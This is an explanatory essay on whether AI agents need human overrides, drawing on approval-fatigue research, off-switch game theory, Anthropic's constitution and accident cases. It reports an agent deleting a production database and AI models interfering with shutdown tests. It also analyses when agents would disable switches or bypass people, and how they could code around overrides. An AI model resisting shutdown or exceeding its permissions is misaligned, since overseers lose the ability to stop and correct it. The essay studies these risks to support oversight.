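People who supervise software agents are more likely to face a permission request than an alarm. A coding agent, for example, may ask before it runs a command or changes a file. The agent waits for the answer, so in principle there is no time limit, but users feel pressure to answer quickly because reading each request carefully delays the result they want.

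Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that frequent approval requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Checking a request properly requires remembering the agent's plan, knowing what it has already done and imagining what could go wrong. Few people will keep doing that after approving dozens of file edits in one morning.

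Experienced users take shortcuts when they supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which found that developers supervising coding agents tended to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are sensible most of the time, but they fail when an agent departs from its plan, as the PocketOS agent did when it deleted the live database.

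A rough calculation shows why people skim. Suppose an agent makes 500 requests, one of which is harmful. Reading each for 20 seconds takes nearly three hours, while glancing at each for one second takes about eight minutes. Suppose also that careful reading raises the chance of catching the harmful request from 10% to 90%. The extra two and a half hours or so are well worth spending if the harm would be the loss of a company's database, but not if it would be a badly named file, and the user often can't tell in advance which it will be.

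The example also shows why the share of requests that users approve is hard to interpret. A user who approves everything without looking has an approval rate of 100%, while one who reads every request and refuses only the harmful one has a rate of 99.8%. The frequency of interruptions is also hard to interpret, because a user who often stops an agent may be attentive or may have an agent that performs badly.

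A better measure is the share of harmful requests that people refuse. A company can estimate this share by inserting a request that is clearly wrong but can't do any damage, such as one to delete a dummy folder labelled as customer data. It should do this rarely, or its staff will start looking for the fakes instead of doing their jobs.

Many agents already involve people often. TinyFish, a web agent company, cites a field study of 86 systems in commercial use, 68% of which ran for ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. Short runs limit how much an agent can do unchecked, but they also lead to repeated requests that people stop reading. TinyFish compares clicking "approve" to a driver putting their hands back on the wheel. The comparison seems fair, because people can do either quickly, well before they understand the situation.

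The evidence on software agents is weaker than the evidence on cars. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper reports no new experiment and draws partly on developers' descriptions of their own work. Such descriptions can show that people get bored and take shortcuts, but not how many seconds a user needs to spot a dangerous command or how often users miss one.

### Why reliable automation makes intervention harder

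People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. It can affect even someone who is alert and focused on the problem. If the agent at PocketOS had asked for permission and explained that its deletion would affect only the test environment, an engineer might well have agreed, because the explanation was plausible and tedious to check. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people also agree with a system more often if they see its answer before forming their own.

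Loss of attention is a different problem. Someone watching a system that rarely fails will start to think about other things, and then needs time to catch up when it does fail. Telling people to concentrate harder is unlikely to fix this, and giving them nothing else to do may make it worse. Zeeb and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Neubauer and colleagues in which drivers of an automated car reacted to an emergency faster if they had been using a phone. When people drove the car themselves, the phone slowed them down. A little activity may keep a bored supervisor alert, though the later studies of reading and video suggest that the effect depends heavily on the activity.

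Skills also fade without practice. TinyFish cites an observational study of four endoscopy centres, where doctors look for bowel growths that can turn into cancer. After the doctors had worked regularly with an AI system, the rate at which they found these growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other changes over the same period may explain part of the drop. But if the AI system caused even half of it, that is worrying for any arrangement that relies on experts to catch an AI's mistakes.

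In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation that combines these problems. As a system handles more of the work, the people responsible for it get less practice and know less about what is going on. They have to step in only when the system fails, and the cases where a good system fails are usually hard. For example, if an agent answers customers' emails well for a year, its supervisor has to handle only the strangest complaints, without having dealt with an ordinary one for months.

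More reliable automation can reduce total harm even if, as Bainbridge argues, it leaves supervisors out of practice. Suppose an agent used to fail 100 times a year and its supervisor caught 90 of the failures. If a better version fails only five times a year, and the supervisor is now so out of practice that she catches just one, the number of harms still falls from ten to four. But a company that expects her to keep catching 90% might give the new agent access to far more valuable data, and then the four harms could easily do more damage than the ten did.

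Mitchell and colleagues add a worry specific to AI. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and if that feedback includes careless approvals, an agent could learn that its bad actions were acceptable. The supervisor would then have more errors to catch. This seems possible, but how much it matters depends on which approvals developers use for training.

### From drivers and pilots to office users

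The times measured in cars can't be applied directly to office users. An office user has it easier in one respect, because a driver who takes over has to drive immediately, while someone who stops an email agent can usually take time to think. If the user only has to press a working stop button, an attentive user could probably do so in two or three seconds, as fast as a driver takes over.

Users have to realise that something is wrong before they can intervene. A driver can easily recognise a broken-down car in the lane as a hazard, but a line of code that deletes a database can look much like one that deletes a temporary file. Drivers may need up to 20 seconds to understand what is happening on a familiar kind of road, and a user could easily need longer to understand an unfamiliar command.

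Experiments also make people look better at intervening than they are, because participants know that something is going to happen. The British participants had to wait only two to four minutes for each takeover request. An office user may go for weeks without a problem, as Summer Yue did with her test inbox. Office users also have less reason than drivers to stay alert, since an email agent's mistake won't seriously injure anyone.

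Airline pilots have years of training, written procedures and a colleague in the next seat, while most people who supervise an office agent have none of these. If conflicting alerts can confuse a trained crew, they can presumably confuse an accountant supervising an agent. But the crashes are not evidence that the accountant would do worse than the pilots, because she doesn't have to keep an aircraft in the air while working out what is wrong.

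There is some evidence from cars, cockpits or clinics that people act before they understand, lose track of what they aren't doing themselves, and get worse at what they don't practise. This general pattern probably carries over to people overseeing AI agents, but the exact number of seconds probably doesn't, so a company that needs one will have to time its own staff. It should also let them practise, because drivers were a second faster at their second takeover than at their first, and many office users have never had to stop an agent in a hurry.

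## The argument that every agent needs a human override

An override can be worth having even if people often use it too late. The argument for putting one on every agent has five premises:

1. An agent may have wrong goals or beliefs that testing missed.
2. Its designers can't list every dangerous situation in advance.
3. A person who can stop the agent will prevent some of the resulting harm.
4. Keeping that ability usually costs less than the harm it prevents.
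5. Somebody has to answer for what the agent does, and nobody can fairly answer for something they had no power to stop.

The premise about answerability is separate from the others, which together weigh the drawbacks of an override against its benefits. Answerability would still matter if an override prevented very little harm.

The premise that an override "usually costs less" supports an override for most agents, but not for every agent. A defender of the universal rule can reply that nobody can reliably pick out the exceptions, since an agent may look safe only because testing missed its errors. This reply is good only if an override is cheap.

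### Errors that testing misses

The PocketOS agent guessed wrongly that its deletion would affect only the test environment. An agent can also have the wrong goal. For example, an agent trained to close support tickets quickly might close them without solving anyone's problem.

Testing catches many such errors but can't rule them out. If an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without a failure, its true failure rate could still be 0.3%, because an agent that fails that often would pass all 1,000 tests about 5% of the time. At 1,000 tasks a day, it would average three failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real work. Summer Yue's test inbox was apparently too small to trigger the compaction that lost her instruction, so another month of testing on it would probably not have revealed the problem.

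Designers can't write down everything an agent must not do. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) compares this to writing a contract, which can never cover every circumstance. Employers deal with this partly by keeping the right to give new instructions. When designers can describe a danger in advance, they should usually block it automatically, because software reacts faster than people. A human override is most useful for dangers nobody thought to describe.

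### What an override is worth

If an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing $500,000 of damage, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. An override that prevents half of that damage is worth $5,000 a year. One that prevents 5%, the rough estimate for an occasional observer at PocketOS, is worth $500 a year.

A button that cuts off the agent's access might cost a few hundred dollars a year to maintain and test, so even the weaker override could pay for itself. Hiring someone to watch the agent all day would cost far more than $10,000. With these invented figures, the premise about cost is true of the button but not of the full-time observer.

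A button is also useful after the first harm, because a malfunctioning agent may go on to cause more. Yue lost some of her emails but stopped the agent in time to save the rest.

### The off-switch game

An off switch is less useful if the agent has a reason to disable it. An agent can have such a reason without fearing death. If its only objective is to fetch coffee, it does better by staying on, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off.

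Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple game to work out when an agent would leave its switch alone. The agent is considering an action worth *U* to a person. It is trying to do what is best for that person, but it doesn't know whether *U* is positive or negative. It has three choices:

- It can act immediately and bypass the person, which is worth *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
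- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which is worth *U*, or switches the agent off, which is worth 0.

Suppose an action has a 0.6 probability of bringing a benefit of 10 and a 0.4 probability of causing a loss of 20. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person can tell whether the action would be beneficial or harmful, waiting for their decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, because they allow the beneficial action and block the harmful one.

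Waiting beats switching off by 6, the expected benefit it keeps, and beats acting by 8, the expected loss it avoids. In general, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is the smaller of these two amounts:

Δ = min{E[*U* | *U* > 0] · P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · P(*U* < 0)} = min{6, 8} = 6

Neither amount can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the person always decides correctly. If the agent is certain that the action is good, the expected loss is zero, so waiting has no advantage. If the agent also thinks the person might decide wrongly, it does better by disabling the switch.

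The person's decision is valuable because it carries information about the action. If a coin toss determined whether the agent acted or was switched off, waiting would be worth −1, halfway between the values of acting and switching off, so the agent would do better to switch itself off.

An agent can be too uncertain to be useful. If it has no information about what people want, it has no basis for choosing which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent becomes less useful if its designers make it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

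The game also assumes that asking the person carries no penalty and that the answer arrives in time, so a deadline could change the result. In the game, the person is the agent's only source of information about *U*. If the agent had another source, it might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler pressing it would be almost no evidence of how well the car was driving.

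Most supervisors are better than a toddler but still make mistakes. In the numerical example, let *e* be the probability that the person gives the wrong answer, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 6 − 14*e*. This is positive when *e* is below 3/7, so waiting is still the best choice if the person is wrong less than about 43% of the time.

That tolerance shrinks quickly as the agent improves. The table holds the benefit at 10 and the loss at 20 and varies how often the proposed action is harmful.

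| Chance that the action is harmful | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect supervisor | Highest error rate at which waiting is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

This weakens the case for having people approve every request, because a user who skims hundreds of them is unlikely to be right 98% of the time.

Even a mediocre supervisor is also worth consulting when the possible loss is large enough. If the action in the last row could cause a loss of 2,000 instead of 20, waiting would be the best choice as long as the supervisor's error rate was no higher than 33%.

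In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared two robots that receive many orders. One follows every order, and the other uses past orders to estimate what the person wants and then acts on the estimate. If the person sometimes gives bad orders and the second robot has an accurate model of how people choose, it does better on average than the first, but it has to disobey sometimes to do so.

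But the result depends on the robot's model of what the person cares about. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of these things could do worse than one that simply obeyed. For example, a shopping agent that considers price and delivery time but not allergies might treat a request for expensive gluten-free bread as a mistake and buy ordinary bread. Including irrelevant considerations did much less harm and made the robot more obedient.

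Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot should obey every order for a trial period. For each order, it should check whether its model would have led it to obey if that order were the only one it had seen. If the model would often have led it to disobey, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

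This objection is weaker against an off switch than against obedience in general. Obeying a mistaken order to delete everything could be disastrous, but obeying a mistaken order to stop usually just loses the benefit of the task. In the numerical example, the loss is 10 from stopping a good action and 20 from failing to stop a bad one. One can consistently want an agent that questions some orders but accepts every order to stop, unless stopping is itself dangerous, as it would be for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

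*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the earlier assumptions about human error to any pattern of beliefs and mistakes, and shows that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) draws attention to an agent that is too sure of what a person wants and also regards that person as irrational. Such an agent has less reason to let the person switch it off, even when its confidence is misplaced and someone needs to stop it.

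### When the agent knows more than the person

Even a person who reasons perfectly may lack information that the agent has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows which version its deletion code suits, but neither knows what the other knows. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what running the code is worth in each.

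| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks permission but can't say which code it has, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. This arrangement is worth 1 on average.

The person and the agent can do better if the agent runs the old code without asking and seeks permission only for the new code. The old code can at worst fail harmlessly, while the new code can crash the computer. This plan is worth (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75. So in the best plan the agent sometimes bypasses the person, even though both want the same thing and neither reasons badly.

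The agent could solve this problem by telling the person which code it has. The person would then allow only the two combinations that work, which is worth (3 + 5)/4, or 2, and asking every time would be the best plan. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer without loss when the person knows everything it knows. But giving the person only a little more information, or letting the agent send only a limited message, can mean that the agent asks less often under the best plan.

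Full information also takes time to read, and it helps only if the agent has its facts right.

Bypassing the person gains 0.75 in this example. The calculation assumes that the agent has no hidden errors, so a designer who suspects that it has some might reasonably give up that gain.

### When the agent is wrong about what people want

In the original game, the agent is uncertain about the person's preferences, but its uncertainty is accurate. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when a programmer makes an error that the agent doesn't allow for.

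In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, which makes the robot score the −50 outcome as +54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the person orders.

The fault causes the loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases can contribute at most 1.9. The robot therefore does more harm than good on average, even if everything else goes perfectly.

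Letting the person order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty robot scores carrying on above shutting down. The robot is uncertain about the person's preferences but not about its own scoring, so it doesn't treat the order as evidence of a fault.

Carey then changes the robot so that it must shut down when ordered, whatever its scoring favours. The person can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. This gives 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average.

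The improvement disappears if the robot can avoid the situation in which the shutdown order works. A large reward for shutting down would remove the robot's reason to avoid that situation, but even a robot without the fault would then shut itself down instead of doing its job. If the reward exactly matches what the robot expects from continuing, the robot will still avoid the switch when doing so brings even a tiny benefit.

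Other work suggests that this difficulty is not limited to Carey's example. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that an agent might not value learning what people want, or might not be certain that it would learn their actual preferences. *The shutdown problem* (2024) contains three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent someone from pressing the shutdown button, or try to get someone to press it.

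Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors. For an email agent, the mail provider's check on whether the agent still has access could serve this purpose, as long as the agent can't restore its own access.

Some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down in tests. An override therefore must not depend on the agent's cooperation.

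### The case against fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and two other researchers at Hugging Face take a stronger position than Mitchell and Ghosh did a year later in their paper on approval fatigue. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. They want developers to build agents that leave people some control, with reliable override systems and ways to verify that an agent can't get around its limits.

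Their scale of autonomy has five levels. At the first, a model produces text that has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, it chooses between paths in the program; at the third, which tool to use; and at the fourth, what to do next and whether to continue. At these four levels, people decide which functions exist, so they can, for example, leave out any that contact outsiders. At the fifth, the agent writes new functions and could create a way of contacting outsiders that its developers never considered.

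The same freedom could let an agent write code that gets around an override. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that steps that look safe individually can be harmful together, and that an agent using a person's accounts may not set off an alarm. For instance, copying a customer list, compressing it and saving it to a shared folder are routine steps, but together they could expose the data.

They reached their conclusion by examining product descriptions, surveys, research and news reports, and considering how more autonomy affects 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency. They found potential benefits as well as risks. Their conclusion is a reasoned judgement, as they did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm.

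One example used to support this argument comes from 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The case is good evidence that a person should decide before an action as drastic and irreversible as a nuclear strike. It is weaker evidence that someone could stop an agent that had already started to act.

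Mitchell and colleagues consider the opposing view that full autonomy could help us understand human intelligence, compensate for human mistakes, or lead to systems that help with problems such as hunger and climate change. They reply that even very capable systems should leave people some control, and they see no clear benefit in removing it completely. This reply is persuasive if the control is an off switch, since an agent can do nearly all its useful work with one installed, but less so if people would have to approve each step.

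The paper's definition leaves unclear whether it covers coding agents, which now routinely write and run new code. The five-level scale would put all of them at the top. But the definition also mentions going beyond limits set in advance, which would exclude an agent confined to a sealed test environment. The narrower reading is easier to defend, because an agent that writes code is much less worrying if the code can't reach the system that would shut the agent down.

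### Anthropic's position on human oversight

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a document that describes how it wants them to behave, and it published the current version in January 2026. In that document, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight during the present period of AI development. If someone with the proper authority tries to stop an action or pause the model, Claude may object openly but should not resist by lying, sabotage or escape. Not undermining oversight should generally take priority over Claude's other values, including its ethical judgement, when they conflict.

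The main reason to give every agent a human override is that training is imperfect. A model could end up with harmful values or false beliefs without being aware of it, and people can't yet verify whether a model's judgement is trustworthy. Askell and Carlsmith compare four possibilities, which the table summarises.

| | The model has good values | The model has bad values |
|---|---|---|
| **It supports oversight** | People lose a little value | People can prevent a disaster |
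| **It undermines oversight** | Things may go well, by luck | The result could be catastrophic |

The comparison depends on how much people lose by restraining a good model. If one model in 100 has bad values, supporting oversight is worthwhile if the harm it prevents from that model is more than 99 times the average loss from restraining a good one. This is plausible if the harm is a catastrophe and the loss is some unfinished work. Askell and Carlsmith expect the loss to be very small, but this is their judgement about future cases, and they haven't measured it.

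The people in charge might also have bad intentions. Askell and Carlsmith accept this and call an AI that always submits to its developers dangerous, because its good behaviour then depends on theirs. They allow Claude to refuse to take part in something it finds abhorrent, and to withhold support from anyone who has stolen the model or bypassed Anthropic's official procedures. These exceptions seem necessary, but they require the model to judge who has proper authority, and a model with bad judgement could get that wrong too.

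Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that they may be imposing restrictions they would regret if they could better verify a model's trustworthiness. They expect to allow more independence as verification improves. For now, they want the model to support oversight even if it rejects their reasons. This support would help with the kind of error Carey describes.

However, this is a form of corrigibility rather than an override. If training can accidentally give a model bad values, it can also fail to make the model accept correction. The reasons in the constitution are therefore equally good reasons for a switch that works when training has failed.

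### Who answers for the agent

Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, reports that Microsoft has proposed a similar rule in a draft code of conduct, which bars its models from resisting shutdown. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, agree with the rule but point out that it does not specify who holds the switch, who decides to use it, and who answers for failing to use it.

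Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish between being able to stop a system and having an identifiable person with the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. OpenAI could have stopped its test run on 27 June, but its responders decided to let it continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record such decisions before acting on them, including the evidence, any objections, and the name of the person who decided. A later review should judge the decision rather than the outcome. Someone who gave good reasons for continuing would have a defence even if things went badly, but someone who ignored a warning without a written reason would not.

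An agent can also keep following an instruction long after the person who gave it is no longer involved. For example, an employee might set up an agent to send payment reminders and then leave the company. If the agent starts demanding money from customers who have already paid, the company needs someone who knows that the agent exists and can turn it off.

Being responsible for an agent doesn't always require the power to stop each of its actions. A company can be responsible for releasing a badly designed agent even if nobody could have prevented a particular mistake, just as a carmaker can be responsible for faulty brakes. Giving an employee a stop button that can't work in time would mostly give the company someone else to blame, without making it more accountable.

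### Which meaning of "always" the argument supports

The five premises strongly support the weakest meaning of "always", that someone must be able to stop the agent eventually. A switch outside the agent's control is usually cheap, limits continuing harm even when the first intervention comes late, and gives a named person the power to end the agent's work.

The case for letting a human stop an agent's action before it takes effect is strong only when the action could do serious and lasting damage. In those cases, it may be worth waiting for a supervisor's decision even if the supervisor is wrong a third of the time. The argument gives little support for requiring human approval of every action, because most actions are minor and people who have to approve all of them are likely to miss the few dangerous ones.

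## The argument against a universal requirement

Many rules on human override expect a person to notice a problem in time, judge it correctly and act on it. Critics doubt that people can do this reliably, and some think that requiring them to try makes things worse. Requiring only an off switch that someone can eventually use is easier to defend.

### False assurance and misplaced blame

A stop button that nobody can use in time may be worse than no button if it makes people less careful. A bank that would never let an agent send large payments by itself might allow it once an employee has a stop button, even though the payments would go through before she could press it. Boeing made a similar mistake with the 737 MAX when it counted on pilots to react immediately.

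Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents about software that helps officials make decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Some restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone. Others require that officials be able to reject the algorithm's recommendations, or call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

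Green argues that these policies rely on abilities that people mostly lack. An agency can get around a ban on purely automated decisions by having an official sign off on each one. Officials who do use their own judgement often use it badly. In one study Green cites, London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges, by contrast, often rejected an algorithm's advice to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of an algorithm's advice may not help, since they can make people trust bad advice more.

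When oversight fails, the nearest person tends to get the blame. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the safety driver faced possible criminal charges. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. These people take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its designers.

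Green would still let governments use human oversight, but he wants an agency first to explain in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and wait for public review and approval. A company could apply a similar test to an agent by timing its staff in drills before it counts the stop button as a safeguard. Mitchell and colleagues, who warned about approval fatigue, also want companies to rotate supervisors, train them to recognise fatigue, and build deliberate pauses into an agent's work. These changes could help someone who has minutes to respond, but even a well-rested supervisor would struggle to intervene within the nine seconds available at PocketOS.

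The risk of unfair blame is a reason to hold the manager who approved the agent responsible, rather than the employee with the button.

Green's evidence is about officials judging individual recommendations, so it has little bearing on whether a company should be able to switch an agent off. Green himself advises people to stop using an algorithm that nobody can fix, which requires some kind of off switch.

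### When people make things worse

In 1979, the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania began losing cooling water through a valve that had jammed open. Backup pumps started automatically, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut them off. More than a third of the reactor's core melted. The operators had a working override, but they misjudged the water level because the control room did not show it directly. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Newspapers blamed human error, but Elish points out that the plant's designers and managers had helped to cause it.

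Experiments suggest that people often make an AI system's results worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured how well people and AI did alone and together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small.

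People and AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better at the task, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better. The table shows how often people, AI and the two together were right in two tasks from one of the studies.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

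In 1,000 hotel reviews, involving a person would result in 40 fewer correct answers. That could happen if, for example, people corrected 60 of the AI's mistakes but changed 100 of its correct answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at knowing when to overrule it.

Better AI has not solved this problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked at 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. The margins of error for the 2024 and 2026 estimates overlap, so the gap has not clearly grown. The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone. AI agents found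 and read the papers, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 at each stage.

These experiments are a better guide to approval than to emergency stops, because in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. An average score can also hide the value of preventing a rare disaster. Suppose a supervisor stops 100 harmless actions, at a cost of $50 each, and one that would have cost $200,000. She is wrong 100 times out of 101 but saves the company a net $195,000.

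The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the division of work may not be the cause. A company could try this by letting the agent make routine decisions and reserving the supervisor for cases where she has information the agent lacks. But if the agent is clearly better at a decision and the supervisor has no extra information, letting her overrule it will probably do more harm than good.

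### When stopping does harm

Suppose an agent is moving a shop's customer records to a new database and deletes each old record after copying it. If someone stops it 40% of the way through, neither database is complete, and the shop may be unable to take orders until an engineer works out which database holds each record. A self-driving car that stops in a live motorway lane is more dangerous, because the drivers behind may not be able to avoid it.

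Good design can remove much of this harm. The agent can keep the old records until it has checked the new ones, so that the shop has a complete database whenever the agent is stopped. The car can keep enough control to reach the hard shoulder. In both cases the agent stops when the supervisor decides it must, in a way the designer chose in advance.

But an agent that chooses when to stop might keep putting it off. If the agent moving the records is faulty, its estimate that it needs another ten minutes may be wrong too. A separate program should therefore set a deadline and cut off the agent's access when time runs out.

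Stopping an agent can also be worth the cost. If repairing a half-finished move would cost $2,000 and letting a faulty agent finish would cost $50,000, the supervisor should stop the agent whenever the chance of a fault is above 4%, since 0.04 × $50,000 = $2,000. A supervisor with only seconds to act can't do this calculation, so the company should decide in advance when the agent should be stopped.

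### An override in the wrong hands

Anyone who can use an override can misuse it. A thief breaking into a company's network might first stop the agent that watches for intruders. A manager could pause the agent that checks expenses, claim a family holiday as a business expense, and then turn the agent back on. People also stop agents by accident. Sending OpenClaw the word "wait" ended the run, which could surprise a user who only wanted a moment to think.

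A universal requirement could make the theft of an override key more damaging if it led companies to share one mechanism. A key that stops every delivery robot in a city is much more useful to a criminal than a key that stops one.

Leaving out the override gives limited protection, however, because an intruder who controls the computer can usually stop the agent anyway, while the owner would have no quick way to regain control. A safer approach is to limit what each person can do. Stealing a redirection command is more dangerous than stealing a stop command, because it lets an intruder use the agent for their own purposes instead of only interrupting its work. A company might therefore let any employee on duty stop an agent but require two people to redirect or restart it. Stopping the agent that watches for intruders should also set off an alarm, since an intruder would want that agent stopped.

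These protections can slow down an honest supervisor. A ten-second login would have taken longer than the whole deletion at PocketOS. How much security is worth adding depends on whether a false stop or a late one would do more damage.

### The cost of keeping someone ready

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least four full-time employees. At $70,000 each, they cost $280,000 a year, which is more than many agents save. If the person on duty watched 100 agents, the cost would fall to $2,800 per agent, but that person could not deal with two emergencies at once.

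The expense can also reduce safety if the agent makes fewer mistakes than people do. Suppose people make 5 serious mistakes in every 10,000 cases and an agent makes 1. If the agent handles 100,000 cases, it will make about 10 serious mistakes. If paying for supervisors means the company can afford to use the agent for only half the cases, and people handle the rest, the agent will make about 5 and people about 25. Even if the supervisors prevent one of the agent's mistakes, the total rises from 10 to 29. Waiting for a person can do similar damage when speed matters, as when an agent has a second to block a fraudulent payment.

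This is a good argument against requiring companies to have someone watch every agent, but not against requiring a cheap off switch. The calculation also depends on knowing that the agent is five times better, even in conditions nobody tested. People's mistakes tend to be scattered, but a bad update can make every copy of an agent fail in the same way at the same time, which is when an off switch is most useful.

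### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. They were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths, under the control of one air traffic controller in Zurich. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a warning system that detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision is likely, issues an instruction to climb or descend, which the pilots have to carry out themselves. The two systems coordinate so that one crew gets the instruction to climb and the other to descend.

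The times below come from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official report by Germany's air accident investigators.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | An alarm alerts controllers in Karlsruhe, who then try to phone Zurich but can't get through |
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The Zurich controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
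| 36 | The Tupolev crew starts to descend; TCAS issues "climb" to the Tupolev and "descend" to the Boeing |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" to the Tupolev |
| 0 | The aircraft collide |

The controller's instruction came seven seconds before the one from TCAS, so the Tupolev crew had already committed to descending. A copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The BFU thought the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

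The controller did not know about the TCAS instructions. He thought he had solved the problem and turned to a third aircraft, which he was handling from another workstation. His colleague was resting, as the company's managers had let night staff do for years. Maintenance work had disabled a visual alarm that would have warned him roughly two and a half minutes before the collision, and he did not know it was off. The work had also cut his main phone lines until the final minute before the collision.

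The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, the automatic system, while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. Either instruction could have prevented the collision if it had been the only one. Simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. The controller's instruction would probably have worked too if the Boeing had stayed level, because the Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below its original altitude when they collided.

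The rules did not settle whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but it also described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, and international guidance left the choice to the pilot's judgement. BFU listed these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes. Controllers had also contradicted the automatic system in earlier cases, which EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, described in *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002). The bulletin was still in preparation when the aircraft collided.

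Soon after the accident, Britain's aviation regulator reminded airlines that crews should follow the automatic system when it conflicts with a controller (UK CAA, 2002). The regulator's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now legally requires pilots to follow the automatic instruction immediately, even against a controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. One reason, FlightGlobal reported, is that a controller's radar is less accurate and updates more slowly than the system on board. In Zurich, the radar picture updated every 12 seconds.

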